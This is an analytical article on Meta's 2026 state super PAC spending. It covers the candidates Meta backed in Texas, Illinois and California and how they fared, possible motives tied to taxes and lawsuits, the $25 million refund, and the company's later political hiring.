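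The Illinois taxes threaten Meta's income much more directly than any AI law the state has passed. They also fit Meta's choice of races better than the lawsuits do, because legislators decide on taxes. Courts may still strike the taxes down, and Maryland has been defending a similar tax on digital advertising for five years. But if Illinois wins and other states copy it, Meta will have a strong reason unrelated to AI to spend on legislative races.

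### Did Meta spend to protect itself in court?

The trials and the election spending coincided, but this is weak evidence of a link, because judges set the trial dates and state law set the primary dates. Meta would probably have bought ads in Texas and Illinois in February even without the lawsuits, because that was when voters were making up their minds.

The autumn of 2025 is more relevant, because that is when Meta committed the money. On October 29, five weeks after giving $45 million to the national group, the company warned investors in its third-quarter results that youth trials in 2026 might "ultimately result in a material loss" (Meta, 2025). The executives who approved the super PACs very likely knew about this legal risk, but that does not show it influenced their decision, and a company of Meta's size always has some large case pending.

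Much of Meta's trouble with AI rules and in court came from state governments, often from the same officials. In August 2025, the month Meta funded its California group, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies with "grave concerns" about how chatbots treated children, according to *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026). Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated whether Meta was marketing its chatbots as mental health tools. Attorneys general will also enforce California's and New York's laws on large AI developers. By early 2026, some of the youth lawsuits included claims about AI chatbots too. A company that wanted less state regulation would therefore have had a reason to start spending even if none of its executives saw AI and child safety as one problem.

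The lawsuits only partly explain Meta's election spending. KGM was a private citizen, the school districts are local bodies, and the FTC is a federal agency. Meta also won the federal case without help from politicians.

There is much less evidence that Meta spent to weaken the cases against it. Its groups do not appear to have spent on any race for attorney general or judge. Known recipients include candidates for state legislatures and for Texas comptroller, and the California group spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra's campaign for governor, according to *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Becerra would be an odd choice if Meta wanted to escape prosecutors, because as California's attorney general in 2019 he took Facebook to court for failing to hand over documents in a privacy investigation.

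The groups could legally have spent on races for attorney general and most state judgeships, which Forge the Future's filed purpose covers. Texas offered an especially good opportunity because Paxton was running for the US Senate, and Republicans voted on his successor as attorney general in the same March primary in which the group was buying ads. Texans also elect their judges. New Mexico, where Meta faced its largest penalty, had an election for attorney general in 2026 too, but no account of the groups' spending mentions that race.

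Meta did give money to help elect attorneys general, but it gave directly from the company. In the second quarter of 2026 it gave $200,000 each to the Democratic and Republican attorneys general associations, which help elect their parties' candidates. The Democratic gift came in April, a month after the New Mexico verdict and four months before the settlement. This looks bad, and Moore's headline presents it that way, but he also found that Meta's giving to the Democratic group was comparable to past years, and Google gave each association $250,000 in the same quarter. Equal gifts to both parties are more likely to get Meta access to attorneys general than to change who holds the office. The gifts also didn't make the states drop their cases, if Meta hoped they would.

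State legislators could not have done much about the cases either. A legislature can lower the maximum fine for deceiving consumers, but the lower limit usually applies only to later conduct. Legislators generally cannot order an elected attorney general to drop a suit or tell a jury what to decide. The attorneys general of Texas, Illinois and California, the three states where Meta's groups were most active, were all part of the August settlement.

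Legislators have far more power over future cases. They decide whether parents may sue over a new kind of harm, how large the penalty is for each violation, and whether Meta or Apple has to check a child's age. Meta openly said it wanted to influence the last of these decisions. The threat of more trials like those of 2026 plausibly made it want that influence more, but the groups' choice of races suggests that it was looking ahead to new laws. The lawsuits already under way would have cost Meta about as much without a super PAC. Whether the cost of those lawsuits later led Meta to take back some of the money is a separate question.

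## Which candidates did Meta back, and did they win?

Meta's own groups backed at least 17 candidates in three states, and most of those with a confirmed result lost. The candidate they spent the most on in Texas lost by more than 33 points, and three of their four candidates in Illinois also lost. In California, their choice for governor, Xavier Becerra, came first in the June primary. California Leads, a committee that Meta helps fund but does not control, had a much better record in the state's legislative races.

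| Candidate | Office | Party | Spent by Meta's groups | Primary | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Texas comptroller | R | $495,000 | Lost | Not on ballot |
| Trent Ashby | Texas Senate | R | $194,000 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| David Cook | Texas Senate | R | $174,000 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Brett Ligon | Texas Senate | R | $152,000 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
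| Eight incumbents | Texas House | R | $215,000 in total | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Paul Kendrick | Illinois House | D | Part of $750,000 | Won | Unconfirmed |
| Jamie Andrade (incumbent) | Illinois House | D | Part of $750,000 | Lost | Not on ballot |
| Aja Kearney | Illinois House | D | Part of $750,000 | Lost | Not on ballot |
| Adam Braun | Illinois House | D | Part of $750,000 | Lost | Not on ballot |
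| Xavier Becerra | Governor of California | D | $1.2 million | Advanced in first place | Unconfirmed |

The Texas amounts come from Waltens, who wrote before the vote. The Texas Tribune confirmed the total afterward but did not follow the individual races, so Hancock's is the only confirmed Texas result.

All of this comes to about $3.2 million, or 5% of the $65 million that Meta had committed.

### Texas

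Forge the Future, the Republican group, spent 40% of its Texas money on Hancock, a candidate for comptroller. The office matters to Meta because it decides which data centers qualify for the state's sales tax exemption, and Meta builds them.

Hancock lost the nomination to Don Huffines, a former state senator who had challenged Governor Greg Abbott from the right in 2022. Huffines won over 57% of the vote, according to The Real Deal's *Real estate favorites head to runoffs in Texas Senate primary, AG race*, which was enough to avoid a runoff. Hancock got 23.6%. He must have looked like a safe choice, since he was already acting comptroller and had Abbott's endorsement. His defeat left Meta with no candidate for comptroller in November.

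Hancock's main weakness was his vote to convict Ken Paxton, the attorney general, at Paxton's 2023 impeachment trial, and half a million dollars of advertising probably could not overcome it. Only one other Republican state senator voted to convict. Many Republican primary voters still liked Paxton, who received 40.7% of the vote in the US Senate primary on the day Hancock lost.

The three candidates for the Texas Senate received $520,000 between them. Ashby and Cook were members of the Texas House, and Ligon was a district attorney. None of them faced an incumbent, because the previous senators had given up their seats or were leaving, so money had a better chance of changing the result. The Senate has 31 members and the House has 150, so a friendly senator is more useful to a company than a friendly representative.

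The eight House incumbents got much less. Cole Hefner and Cody Harris received nearly $38,000 each, Morgan Meyer about $29,000, and Helen Kerwin and Pat Curry between $27,000 and $30,000 each. Caroline Harris Davila received about $23,000, Lacey Hull about $21,000 and Janie Lopez just under $9,000. Sums like these pay for some mail and online ads, and look more like a way to build goodwill than a serious attempt to decide an election. Two of the eight had led committees that matter to data centers. In the 2025 session, Meyer chaired the House committee on taxes, and Harris chaired the one on natural resources, which handles water.

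Incumbents usually win, but the ones Meta backed were less safe than most. In 2024, Republican primary voters ousted more than a dozen members of the Texas House, and Kerwin won her seat by beating one of them. The November 2026 election was also risky, because Meyer in Dallas, Hull in Houston and Lopez in South Texas held some of the state's more closely divided seats and Democrats did well nationally that day. Meta may have helped some Republicans win primaries in March who then lost in November.

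### Illinois

Making Our Tomorrow, the Democratic group, won one of its four races, which IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* called "a dismal showing." Kendrick won the nomination for a seat in Chicago, where the Democratic nominee nearly always wins in November. Andrade lost his Illinois House seat, and Kearney and Braun also lost.

IPM Newsroom put the group's spending at about $750,000, slightly more than the group reported in its tax filing. By either figure, the group spent an average of less than $190,000 per race.

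American Future, a PAC funded by the sports-betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel, also backed Meta's three losing candidates, Andrade, Kearney and Braun. It spent more than $2.5 million on ten legislative races because it wanted to stop towns from taxing betting. If it divided the money evenly, it spent about $250,000 on each race, more than Meta did. Voters who disliked outside money in those races could have been reacting to mailers from Meta, American Future or both.

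American Future won all seven races that Meta stayed out of and lost all three that Meta entered. If Meta's involvement were unrelated to the results, the chance of the three losses falling in exactly those races would be 1 in 120. Meta's support could have hurt its candidates, and Braun's opponent did try to use it against him by tying him to Mark Zuckerberg. But Meta's group had registered only five weeks before the vote and may well have picked races that were already close or going badly. Four of American Future's seven winners were incumbents, which made them easier to elect. Striking patterns are also easy to find after the fact in only ten results.

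Illinois law may also have weakened the effect of the money. Meta and American Future together very likely spent more than $100,000 on each of the three losing candidates, enough to lift the state's contribution limits and let their opponents' donors give any amount.

### The governor's race in California

META California's support for Becerra became an issue before the June primary. His rival Tom Steyer, a billionaire who largely paid for his own campaign, attacked it in a press release titled *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs*. His campaign said Meta put $950,000 into helping Becerra hours before it told 8,000 employees they would lose their jobs. Steyer's spokesperson, Kevin Liao, said Becerra was Meta's "best bet to protect their profits regardless of the human cost."

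The layoffs and the decision to spend the $950,000 had little to do with each other, though the timing made for a good attack. The $950,000 comes to about $119 for each person laid off. The press release also accused Becerra of ignoring the technology industry's abuses when he was attorney general. That accusation is only partly fair, because he took Facebook to court in 2019.

Steyer had a stronger point about why Meta might prefer Becerra. He wanted to tax AI and spend the money on workers, and said he was the only candidate with such a plan. If Meta mainly wanted to avoid Steyer, it could prefer Becerra without agreeing with him about much.

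Meta also provided a small part of Becerra's support. Steyer for Governor's *Special Interests Spend Record $51 Million to Boost Xavier Becerra* counted money spent for Becerra and against Steyer together. Meta's $1.2 million would be a little over 2% of that total, though Meta also helped fund a Chamber of Commerce committee that contributed to the total. Labor and community health groups sponsored the largest committee formed to support Becerra. That committee's top contributors gave $14.05 million, about twelve times what Meta's group spent, according to the FPPC (2026), the state's campaign finance regulator.

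Becerra won 28% of the primary vote and Steve Hilton, a Republican, won 25%, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026). Both advanced to the November election, and Steyer was eliminated. Becerra had a clear advantage in November because California has not had a Republican governor since Arnold Schwarzenegger left office in 2011.

Meta chose better than many technology executives did. Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, received more from the industry than anyone else in the race, but got about 4% of the vote. *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*, Firstenberg's critical report on technology donors, puts direct contributions to his campaign at over $13 million and outside spending in his favor at more than $21 million. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told Greene (2026), in *Tech Billionaires Have Poured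 Historic Sums Into California Races*, that technology money could not replace a record in office and name recognition. Becerra had both without Meta's help, having served as attorney general and in President Biden's cabinet.

META California also gave $602,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a ballot measure for a state bond to fund veterans' and affordable housing, according to the FPPC. OpenAI and Anthropic gave $500,000 each. The measure had no organized opponent large enough for the FPPC to list, so the campaign hardly needed the money to counter opposition. But carpenters' unions and affordable housing groups supported the measure, and paying for their campaign could help a company win allies in Sacramento.

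### The California Legislature

Meta's money achieved more in the legislative races, where it was pooled with other companies' money. California Leads had spent $17 million by the November election, most of it from Meta and Google (Wolffe, 2026, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*). If Meta gave nothing beyond its $5 million from 2025, it paid for about 29% of that spending.

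A similar committee, Grow California, spent $24 million. Its main donors were Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive, and Tim Draper, a venture capitalist. Meta did not run it, but it often backed the same candidates as Meta's committee. Both favored moderate Democrats over more progressive ones.

Four Democrats who ran for the Assembly show where Meta's money went:

| Candidate | City | Spent by California Leads | June primary | November |
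|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Pulido | Cerritos | About $1.26 million | Advanced | Won |
| Andrae Gonzales | Bakersfield | More than $1.66 million | Advanced | Unconfirmed |
| David Penaloza | Santa Ana | More than $820,000 | Advanced | Unconfirmed |
| Annalisa Perea | Fresno | Unknown | Advanced | Won |

The figures for Gonzales and Penaloza come from Firstenberg and cover the primary. Greene reported that Pulido had received only about $250,000 from California Leads. That is probably a single payment or an error, since Firstenberg gives about five times as much, as does Hews (2026), a local newspaper publisher who used filings through May 29. *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) reports in a photo caption that Perea had support from a "Meta-funded political action committee." It does not name the committee, which could have been California Leads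 or Meta's own group.

Firstenberg found that eleven of the twelve candidates California Leads and Grow California supported advanced from the June primary. Wolffe found that almost all of the candidates favored by the new technology-funded groups won in November. At least nine Democrats with business backing are going to the legislature.

#### Pulido against Briceño

Pulido's race is the one where the money most plausibly changed the result. His main Democratic rival for an open seat in Orange and Los Angeles counties was Ada Briceño, a leader of a hotel workers' union. She had endorsements from the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders, and her campaign's polling in April showed her well ahead of him.

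Outside groups then spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido before the June primary, Wolffe reported. Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000. Briceño did not finish in the top two. She told Wolffe that Pulido advanced only because outside groups had spent about $10 million to beat her.

A losing candidate's private poll is weak evidence, and an early lead often means only that more voters have heard of one candidate. Still, $9.2 million is a very large sum for one Assembly primary, almost twelve times the state's voluntary spending ceiling for a candidate, and it probably made some difference.

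It is much harder to say what Meta's share did. Hews listed these larger spenders and several others:

- Grow California spent more than $3.2 million.
- Airbnb spent nearly $1 million through its own committee for Pulido.
- The state's hotel association spent nearly $900,000 for Pulido and against Briceño.
- A committee funded by apartment owners and life sciences companies spent more than $700,000.

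California Leads contributed about 14% of the $9.2 million. Meta could have funded at most about half of that, or 7% of the total. Hotels and Airbnb are competitors, but both had reasons unrelated to AI to fear a hotel workers' leader in the legislature. Pulido might well have advanced without Meta's money.

California Leads spent its money in this race supporting Pulido, while Grow California paid for many of the attacks on Briceño. But Voice of OC (2026) named Meta among the businesses funding the committees that ran ads against Briceño. Meta may have funded some of those committees through other groups it gives to, such as the Chamber of Commerce. Briceño's supporters also had money, including $500,000 from two card rooms, but far less than Pulido's.

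#### Penaloza against Lopez

Penaloza's main rival, Jessie Lopez, was a fellow member of the Santa Ana city council. Both Democrats advanced in June, with Lopez fewer than 1,000 votes behind, and faced each other again in November.

Unlike Briceño, Lopez had allies who could spend on a scale similar to their opponents'. One committee for Lopez received $2.455 million from its top contributors, mostly unions, according to the FPPC. A business committee for Penaloza received about $1.15 million, including $100,000 from California Leads. Grow California had also spent more than $1.1 million on ads against Lopez by the primary.

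The filings for this race also show that Meta's money can reach candidates through committees that don't carry its name. Meta is one of the two top donors to the California Medical Association's committee, which gave $75,000 to the group supporting Penaloza and $100,000 to support Sara Deen, an Assembly candidate in the South Bay area of Los Angeles County. Doctors have their own reasons for backing a candidate, so these races should not be counted among Meta's wins and losses.

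#### A defeat that was not Meta's

Jackie Elward, a progressive Democrat with union support, won an Assembly seat north of San Francisco even though a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million for her opponent. The money became a central issue in the race, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). The super PAC matches Grow California's description, and Meta's groups do not appear to have taken part, so the race counts as a loss for technology money but not for Meta.

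### Did Meta spend in other states?

The candidates known to have received help from Meta's groups all ran in Texas, Illinois or California. California had its own $20 million fund, so the only known results for the $45 million meant for the rest of the country are from Texas and Illinois, both in March.

The groups may have supported candidates elsewhere later in the year, which their year-end IRS reports could still show. Spending through a local committee would be harder to find, as it was with the doctors' committee in California. But a large campaign under Meta's name in another state would probably have led to press coverage or complaints from an opponent, as it did in the first three states.

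### What is the win rate?

Candidates backed by Meta's own groups won two of the six primaries with confirmed results (33%), counting Becerra's first place as a win. Excluding Andrade, the only incumbent among the six, they won two of five (40%).

Leaving out incumbents usually lowers a group's win rate, but it raises this one because the eight Texas incumbents are among the candidates without a confirmed result. The possible range for all 17 candidates is more useful.

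| Candidates counted | If all 11 unconfirmed candidates lost | If all 11 won |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 2 of 17 (12%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |
| Without the 9 incumbents | 2 of 8 (25%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The eight Texas incumbents probably won most of their primaries. If they all won, Meta's overall win rate would be between 59% and 76%, depending on the three Texas Senate races, but its win rate without incumbents would still be between 25% and 63%. The difference would come from sitting legislators, most of whom did not need the help.

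Counting candidates also gives cheap races too much weight. The eight incumbents make up two-thirds of Meta's Texas candidates but received only about 17% of the money. Hancock's loss counts as one result out of twelve, though Meta spent more than twice as much on him as on all eight incumbents combined. Judged by spending, Meta's Texas results would have been disappointing even if all its other candidates won.

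California Leads' known candidates were mostly local politicians rather than sitting legislators, so incumbency does not explain the eleven successes out of twelve that it shares with Grow California. The primary rules partly explain them, because two candidates advance from each race and even a distant second counts as a success. In a race with four equally strong candidates, each would have a 50% chance of advancing.

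November results in California can also mislead. According to KQED, political analysts thought the technology groups mostly won because they backed Democrats in safe Democratic districts. That explains wins over Republicans, but not over other Democrats. CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) found that many of the most expensive races were between two Democrats in safe districts, where the party label could not help either candidate. Pulido's difficult contest was against Briceño in June, while Penaloza's was still to come in November.

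Even a high win rate would not show that Meta's money mattered. Political groups try to pick winners, and a legislator who was going to win anyway will still be grateful for the help. Judging the money's effect requires a rough idea of what would have happened without it. Briceño's poll provides weak evidence of this in one race, and there is even less evidence in the others. The losses are also ambiguous, because Hancock might have done even worse without Meta's support.

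Other donors' spending makes the problem worse, because so many donors spend on the same few races that several can claim the same victory. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that outside groups had spent more than $128 million on California's legislative races by October 29, up from $74.2 million in 2022. Technology interests supplied at least 20% of the contributions to those groups.

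### What have the winners done about AI?

The winners have done little about AI so far, partly because the new ones have not taken office. California's new legislators will be sworn in on December 7, and those in Texas and Illinois start in January.

The candidates' campaigns give few clues about why Meta backed them. Pulido ran on education, affordable housing and public safety, and Penaloza and Gonzales ran on housing and the cost of living. Firstenberg found that ads for such candidates deliberately left out AI. Briceño and Lopez, who ran against Pulido and Penaloza, both called for regulating AI, which gave a technology company a reason to oppose them whatever it thought of their rivals.

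Becerra had said little more about AI. Steyer's campaign complained that Becerra's AI proposals were thin and that he gave a "rambling non-answer" when asked about data centers and AI rules in a debate. The complaint came from a rival, but it would have been an odd one to make about a candidate with a detailed AI plan. If Becerra won in November, Meta helped elect a governor who had made few promises about AI in either direction.

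Most of the eight Texas incumbents must have voted for the state's mild AI law, because it passed the House almost unanimously in 2025. That vote doesn't show much about how they would treat a stricter bill. The leaders of both chambers have listed data centers among their priorities, The Texas Tribune reported, so any of the eight who kept their seats will face a harder choice in 2027 between the industry and constituents worried about their water.

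## Why did Meta take back $25 million?

Meta has not explained the refunds. When the New York Times revealed them on October 16, 2026, a company spokesperson called them part of "adjustments" and declined to say more, according to Anastasakos. The most likely reason is that Meta's national group had far more money than it could use after the spring primaries, while public anger about data centers was making the remaining races riskier. This explanation, like every other one offered, is inferred from dates and amounts.

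The national group, the American Technology Excellence Project, made two refunds in July and August totaling $22 million, almost half of what it had received. META California returned $3 million in August, only 15% of what it had received. A good explanation should account for that difference.

The refunds probably became public through the groups' third-quarter reports to the IRS, which were due on October 15, the day before the Times story. Until then, state legislators had reason to think that Meta still had most of the $65 million to spend. California's legislature had finished its session for the year before the refunds became public.

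### The ledger

Meta put in $65 million and took out $25 million, which left $40 million with the groups. Filings and press reports account for only about $4.2 million of that.

| | National group and the two party groups | META California | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received from Meta | $45 million | $20 million | $65 million |
| Refunded to Meta | $22 million | $3 million | $25 million |
| Left for elections | $23 million | $17 million | $40 million |
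| Known spending | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Unspent or untraced | $20.9 million | $14.9 million | $35.8 million |

For the Republican and Democratic groups, the known spending in the first column is what they reported to the IRS through March 31. For the California group, it is $1.2 million for Xavier Becerra's campaign for governor, $602,000 for the housing bond and about $300,000 spent in 2025. The national group may also have given about $500,000 to another political organization, though rounding in its reported donations could explain that sum.

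The last row of the table combines money the groups still held with spending that nobody has reported, such as polling, consultants or later advertising. Most of the total was probably unspent, because rival candidates and reporters watch state filings, and $36 million of advertising in state races would have been very hard to miss. The two party groups also had about $3.4 million at the end of March, enough to keep buying ads for months without asking the national group for more. The groups' year-end reports, due around the end of January 2027, should show how much they spent.

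On these figures, Meta got back about six times as much as its groups are known to have spent.

### Was it still record spending?

News stories often treated the amounts pledged, paid and spent as the same. Anastasakos describes the $65 million as money Meta "pledged," but Meta had already paid it, or there would have been nothing to refund. A payment to a super PAC becomes election spending only when the group buys something, and until then the donor can get the money back, as Meta did.

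Meta's payments were certainly a record for the company, and so was the $40 million that stayed with the groups. The record for actual spending depends on what one compares it with:

- Meta's corporate PAC spent about $3 million from 2013 through 2024. The super PACs' known spending is already more than a third higher than that.
- Adding the 2016 party conventions and the 2025 inauguration brings Meta's earlier total to a little over $6 million, which is more than the $4.2 million traced to its super PACs.
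- Adding Meta's $5 million gift to California Leads, which had spent most of its money by November, brings the new total to about $9 million and restores the record.

The second comparison is a rather unfair test of whether Meta set a record, because conventions and inaugurations do not decide who wins. Meta very probably spent more on elections in 2026 than in all its earlier years together. But on the evidence so far, the margin was a few million dollars, much smaller than the $65 million figure suggests.

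Meta's funding of the nonprofit American Edge is harder to compare because the group's ads were about bills, so the money does not count as election spending. Still, after the refunds, Meta's four super PACs had kept only slightly more than the $38 million that American Edge had very probably received from Meta by 2021.

### Did Meta need the money, or want to avoid trouble in court?

Meta did not need the cash. Its AI commitments had reached $454.52 billion by its third-quarter report, according to Rijo. That is about 18,000 times the refunds. If Meta leaves the New Mexico privacy penalty unpaid, the interest will exceed $25 million in less than three days.

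The dates do not fit either, because the first refund came in July, before the August settlement with the states and the October penalty of $25 billion.

Legal caution is a more plausible motive than legal costs, but two facts count against it. Meta was about to face 29 states in a federal trial, and it might have preferred not to spend heavily on state elections during it. But in the second quarter it had given money to both parties' attorneys general associations, and a company worried about appearances would surely have canceled those gifts first. Legal caution also doesn't explain why the California group kept so much of its money, since California's attorney general helped lead the states' case.

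### Did Meta turn to Washington instead?

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding," which means no court will enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

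Mark Zuckerberg played an unusually large part in the accord. According to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he proposed it at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event but did not sign.

The accord may have given Meta a friendlier partner in Washington than it had in the states, but it cannot have caused the refunds. Zuckerberg only began thinking about the accord at that dinner, a week before the signing, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Meta had received its last known refund at least three weeks earlier.

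Both could still result from an earlier decision to focus on the federal government, but there is little evidence of one. Meta's federal lobbying stayed almost flat through the summer, so the refunded money did not go there. Meta had also been courting the White House long before the summer. Its gift to the White House ballroom has been known since 2025, and Anastasakos reports that documents obtained by the Washington Post have since confirmed the amount as $5 million. Meta was funding the ballroom and state super PACs at the same time rather than choosing between them.

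The accord would also have been a poor substitute for friendly state legislators. It does not override any state law or help a company get a town's permission to build a data center. At most, Meta can cite it when arguing that states should wait before passing their own rules.

### Did the primaries put Meta off?

The national group paid for the campaigns in Texas, where Kelly Hancock lost badly, and Illinois, where three of the four Democrats it backed lost. The California group's choice for governor finished first. The national group then returned a larger share of its money than the California group did, as one would expect if Meta was reacting to the results.

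But the last of those losses came on March 17, and the first refund came in July. Companies can be slow, and Meta may have wanted to see how California voted in June, but a delay of more than three months weakens the link. Meta's party groups had also used only about $2 million of a $45 million fund, so Meta would have been giving up after hardly trying. Hancock's defeat had an obvious local cause, his vote to convict Ken Paxton, so a sensible strategist would not have concluded much from it about other states.

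Meta may have learned from the primaries that its name could hurt the candidates it backed. Opponents used its support against Adam Braun in Illinois and Becerra in California, and lost almost nothing by doing so.

### Did public anger put Meta off?

The dates fit this explanation better. San Marcos banned data centers in June, and Governor Greg Abbott turned against rural ones at the end of that month. The first refund followed within weeks. By July, a candidate who might have welcomed Meta's help in February had good reason to avoid it.

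Other AI donors became more careful at about the same time. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the industry's super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending on congressional races into contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Sledge's figures cover federal races and other companies' groups, so they aren't direct evidence about Meta, but they make it less likely that Meta's reasons were unique to the company.

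This explanation has two problems. Meta's known ads did not mention AI, so voters' dislike of data centers would have mattered mainly where an opponent told them Meta was paying. The backlash also increased Meta's need for allies in state government, so if it expected statehouses to consider moratoriums, it could reasonably have decided to spend more.

### Had Meta run out of useful races?

By July, most primaries were over, including those in Texas, Illinois and California. Meta had built its groups for primaries, where it could support one candidate against a rival from the same party without offending the other party.

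This arrangement works badly in a general election. To help a Republican, Meta has to oppose a Democrat, who may win and hold it against the company. In a safe district, there is no need to help anyone. Opposing Democrats was riskier than usual in 2026 because they were expected to do well. By October, Hoffman (2026) was writing in *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* of a "projected blue wave" in Washington that threatened technology companies with more scrutiny.

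California was different because several of its November races were still between two Democrats, and Becerra faced another round of voting. This best explains why META California kept $17 million while the national group returned nearly half its money.

Meta could instead have left the money where it was until 2028. Leading the Future, the rival network, did something similar and ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan. Meta's national group may well have ended with a similar sum, which would mean Meta did not take back all the money it had no use for.

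But Meta loses almost nothing by taking a refund, since it could put the $25 million back in a day if a race seemed worth it, and critics now have a smaller number to quote. If Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project was right that the money worked by frightening legislators, the refund weakened that effect a little, though a legislator in a hard race would fear $40 million almost as much as $65 million.

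Meta probably took back the $25 million both because most of the races where its approach made sense had already passed and because public anger made the remaining ones less attractive.

### What did Meta do next?

Meta reorganized the department that deals with governments. On October 20, four days after the Times story, Allen (2026) reported in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* that Kaplan had agreed to stay through the midterms and would leave in 2027. Kaplan had built Meta's US policy team and helped the company form a close relationship with the Trump administration. Nothing connects his departure to the refunds.

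Two Republicans will take over most of his work. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, who served in Trump's first administration, will add external affairs to her job. She also helps lead Meta Compute, the division that builds the company's AI infrastructure. C.J. Mahoney, the chief legal officer and a former Trump trade official, will take on some responsibility for policy. He led the negotiations for the August settlement.

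Allen's list includes Brian Rice, a former aide to the Democrat John Kerry who ran META California and chaired the Illinois group. Meta promoted him to head of US government affairs earlier in 2026. Allen does not say whether this happened before the primaries, but Rice kept the job after the refunds. He is the person most closely associated with the super PACs, so Meta does not seem to have regarded them as an embarrassing mistake.

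On October 31 Axios reported that Meta had assembled a political team from both parties. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta hires bipartisan political team*, lists seven people whom the company had hired or promoted:

| Name | Earlier work | Party background |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Hacker | Aide to Representative Jim Clyburn | Democratic |
| Nick Schmit | Aide to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo | Democratic |
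| Brian Rice | Aide to John Kerry | Democratic |
| Josh Raffel | Official in Trump's first administration | Republican |
| Pat Trueman | Trump's 2024 campaign | Republican |
| Tucker Bounds | Spokesman for John McCain's 2008 campaign | Republican |
| C.J. Mahoney | Trade official under Trump | Republican |

The team on the list is not entirely new. Bounds had been at Meta for more than a dozen years, Mahoney had arrived in January, and Rice was already running super PACs in 2025. The group still leans slightly Republican, and more so if Powell McCormick, who ranks above it, is counted. Rudl (2026) remarks in *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta*, an article for the German site netzpolitik.org, that Meta was trying to look only "a little" more bipartisan than before.

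The new hires' jobs are more revealing than their parties. Hacker, who came from TikTok, and Raffel are both vice presidents for "Compute Initiatives," according to Rudl. When Zuckerberg appointed Powell McCormick, he said her work would include partnerships with governments to build and finance Meta's infrastructure. Meta had publicly justified its super PACs by citing AI laws, but by the autumn much of its political hiring was aimed at getting data centers built. It was also trying to persuade communities directly that they would benefit from these projects, under the slogan "The Future Is for Everyone."

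This looks like a return to Meta's older habit of influencing whoever holds office. Employing a few well-connected people costs far less than $65 million, and those people are useful whichever party wins. But the new team does not replace the super PACs, since Meta could afford both many times over.

### Plans for the 2027 state sessions

Meta does not appear to have announced any plans for the state legislative sessions that begin in January 2027. These sessions matter a great deal to the company, especially in Texas. The legislature there normally meets only every second year, so a data center law that fails in 2027 may have to wait until 2029. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, wants a moratorium until the state passes new rules, so Meta cannot count on legislative inaction to protect it.

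The money left in the super PACs will not help much with this, because those groups exist to influence elections. Meta will have to rely on its lobbyists and the organizations it works with. Its 2025 list of these organizations includes the Data Center Coalition, the Texas Association of Business and the Texas House's Innovation and Technology Caucus, whose members will vote on the bills.

Meta has not said that it will close the super PACs. Its political engagement page still presents all four as a way it supports state candidates. The page links to lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, so it was updated around the time of the refunds or later. If the groups do hold most of the untraced $35.8 million, Meta could begin the 2028 campaign with more than eight times what they are known to have spent in this one.

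## Does this kind of spending change elections and laws?

Outside spending can change who wins a primary or a race for a little-known office, and states that had to allow more of it ended up with laws somewhat friendlier to business. But AI and cryptocurrency groups lost most of the close general elections they spent on in 2026. The roughly $4.2 million traced to Meta's own groups is too little to judge the effect of its spending, so the better evidence comes from groups that spent far more and from research on earlier elections.

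### How did other industries spend?

Leading the Future, like Meta, wants light regulation of AI. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, the group said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. It spends mainly on congressional races but also helped fund a group supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story on Michigan Public.

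Public First, its rival network, wants stronger safeguards. The AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm in February 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) described one of the network's super PACs as funded by Anthropic, but Sledge reported that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. The gift may still help the network's election efforts indirectly, because other donors don't have to pay for the nonprofit's other work.

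Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, predates both AI networks. Sledge describes its method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want strict rules, and giving to allies in both parties.

The group most like Meta's is American Future, the sports-betting PAC that also spent on Illinois legislative primaries. Among the candidates IPM Newsroom lists, four of the five incumbents the PAC backed won, as did three of the five other candidates it backed.

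| Group | Main donors | Aim | Offices | Usual tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's four groups | Meta | Fewer and lighter state AI laws | State | Praise for incumbents and candidates for open seats |
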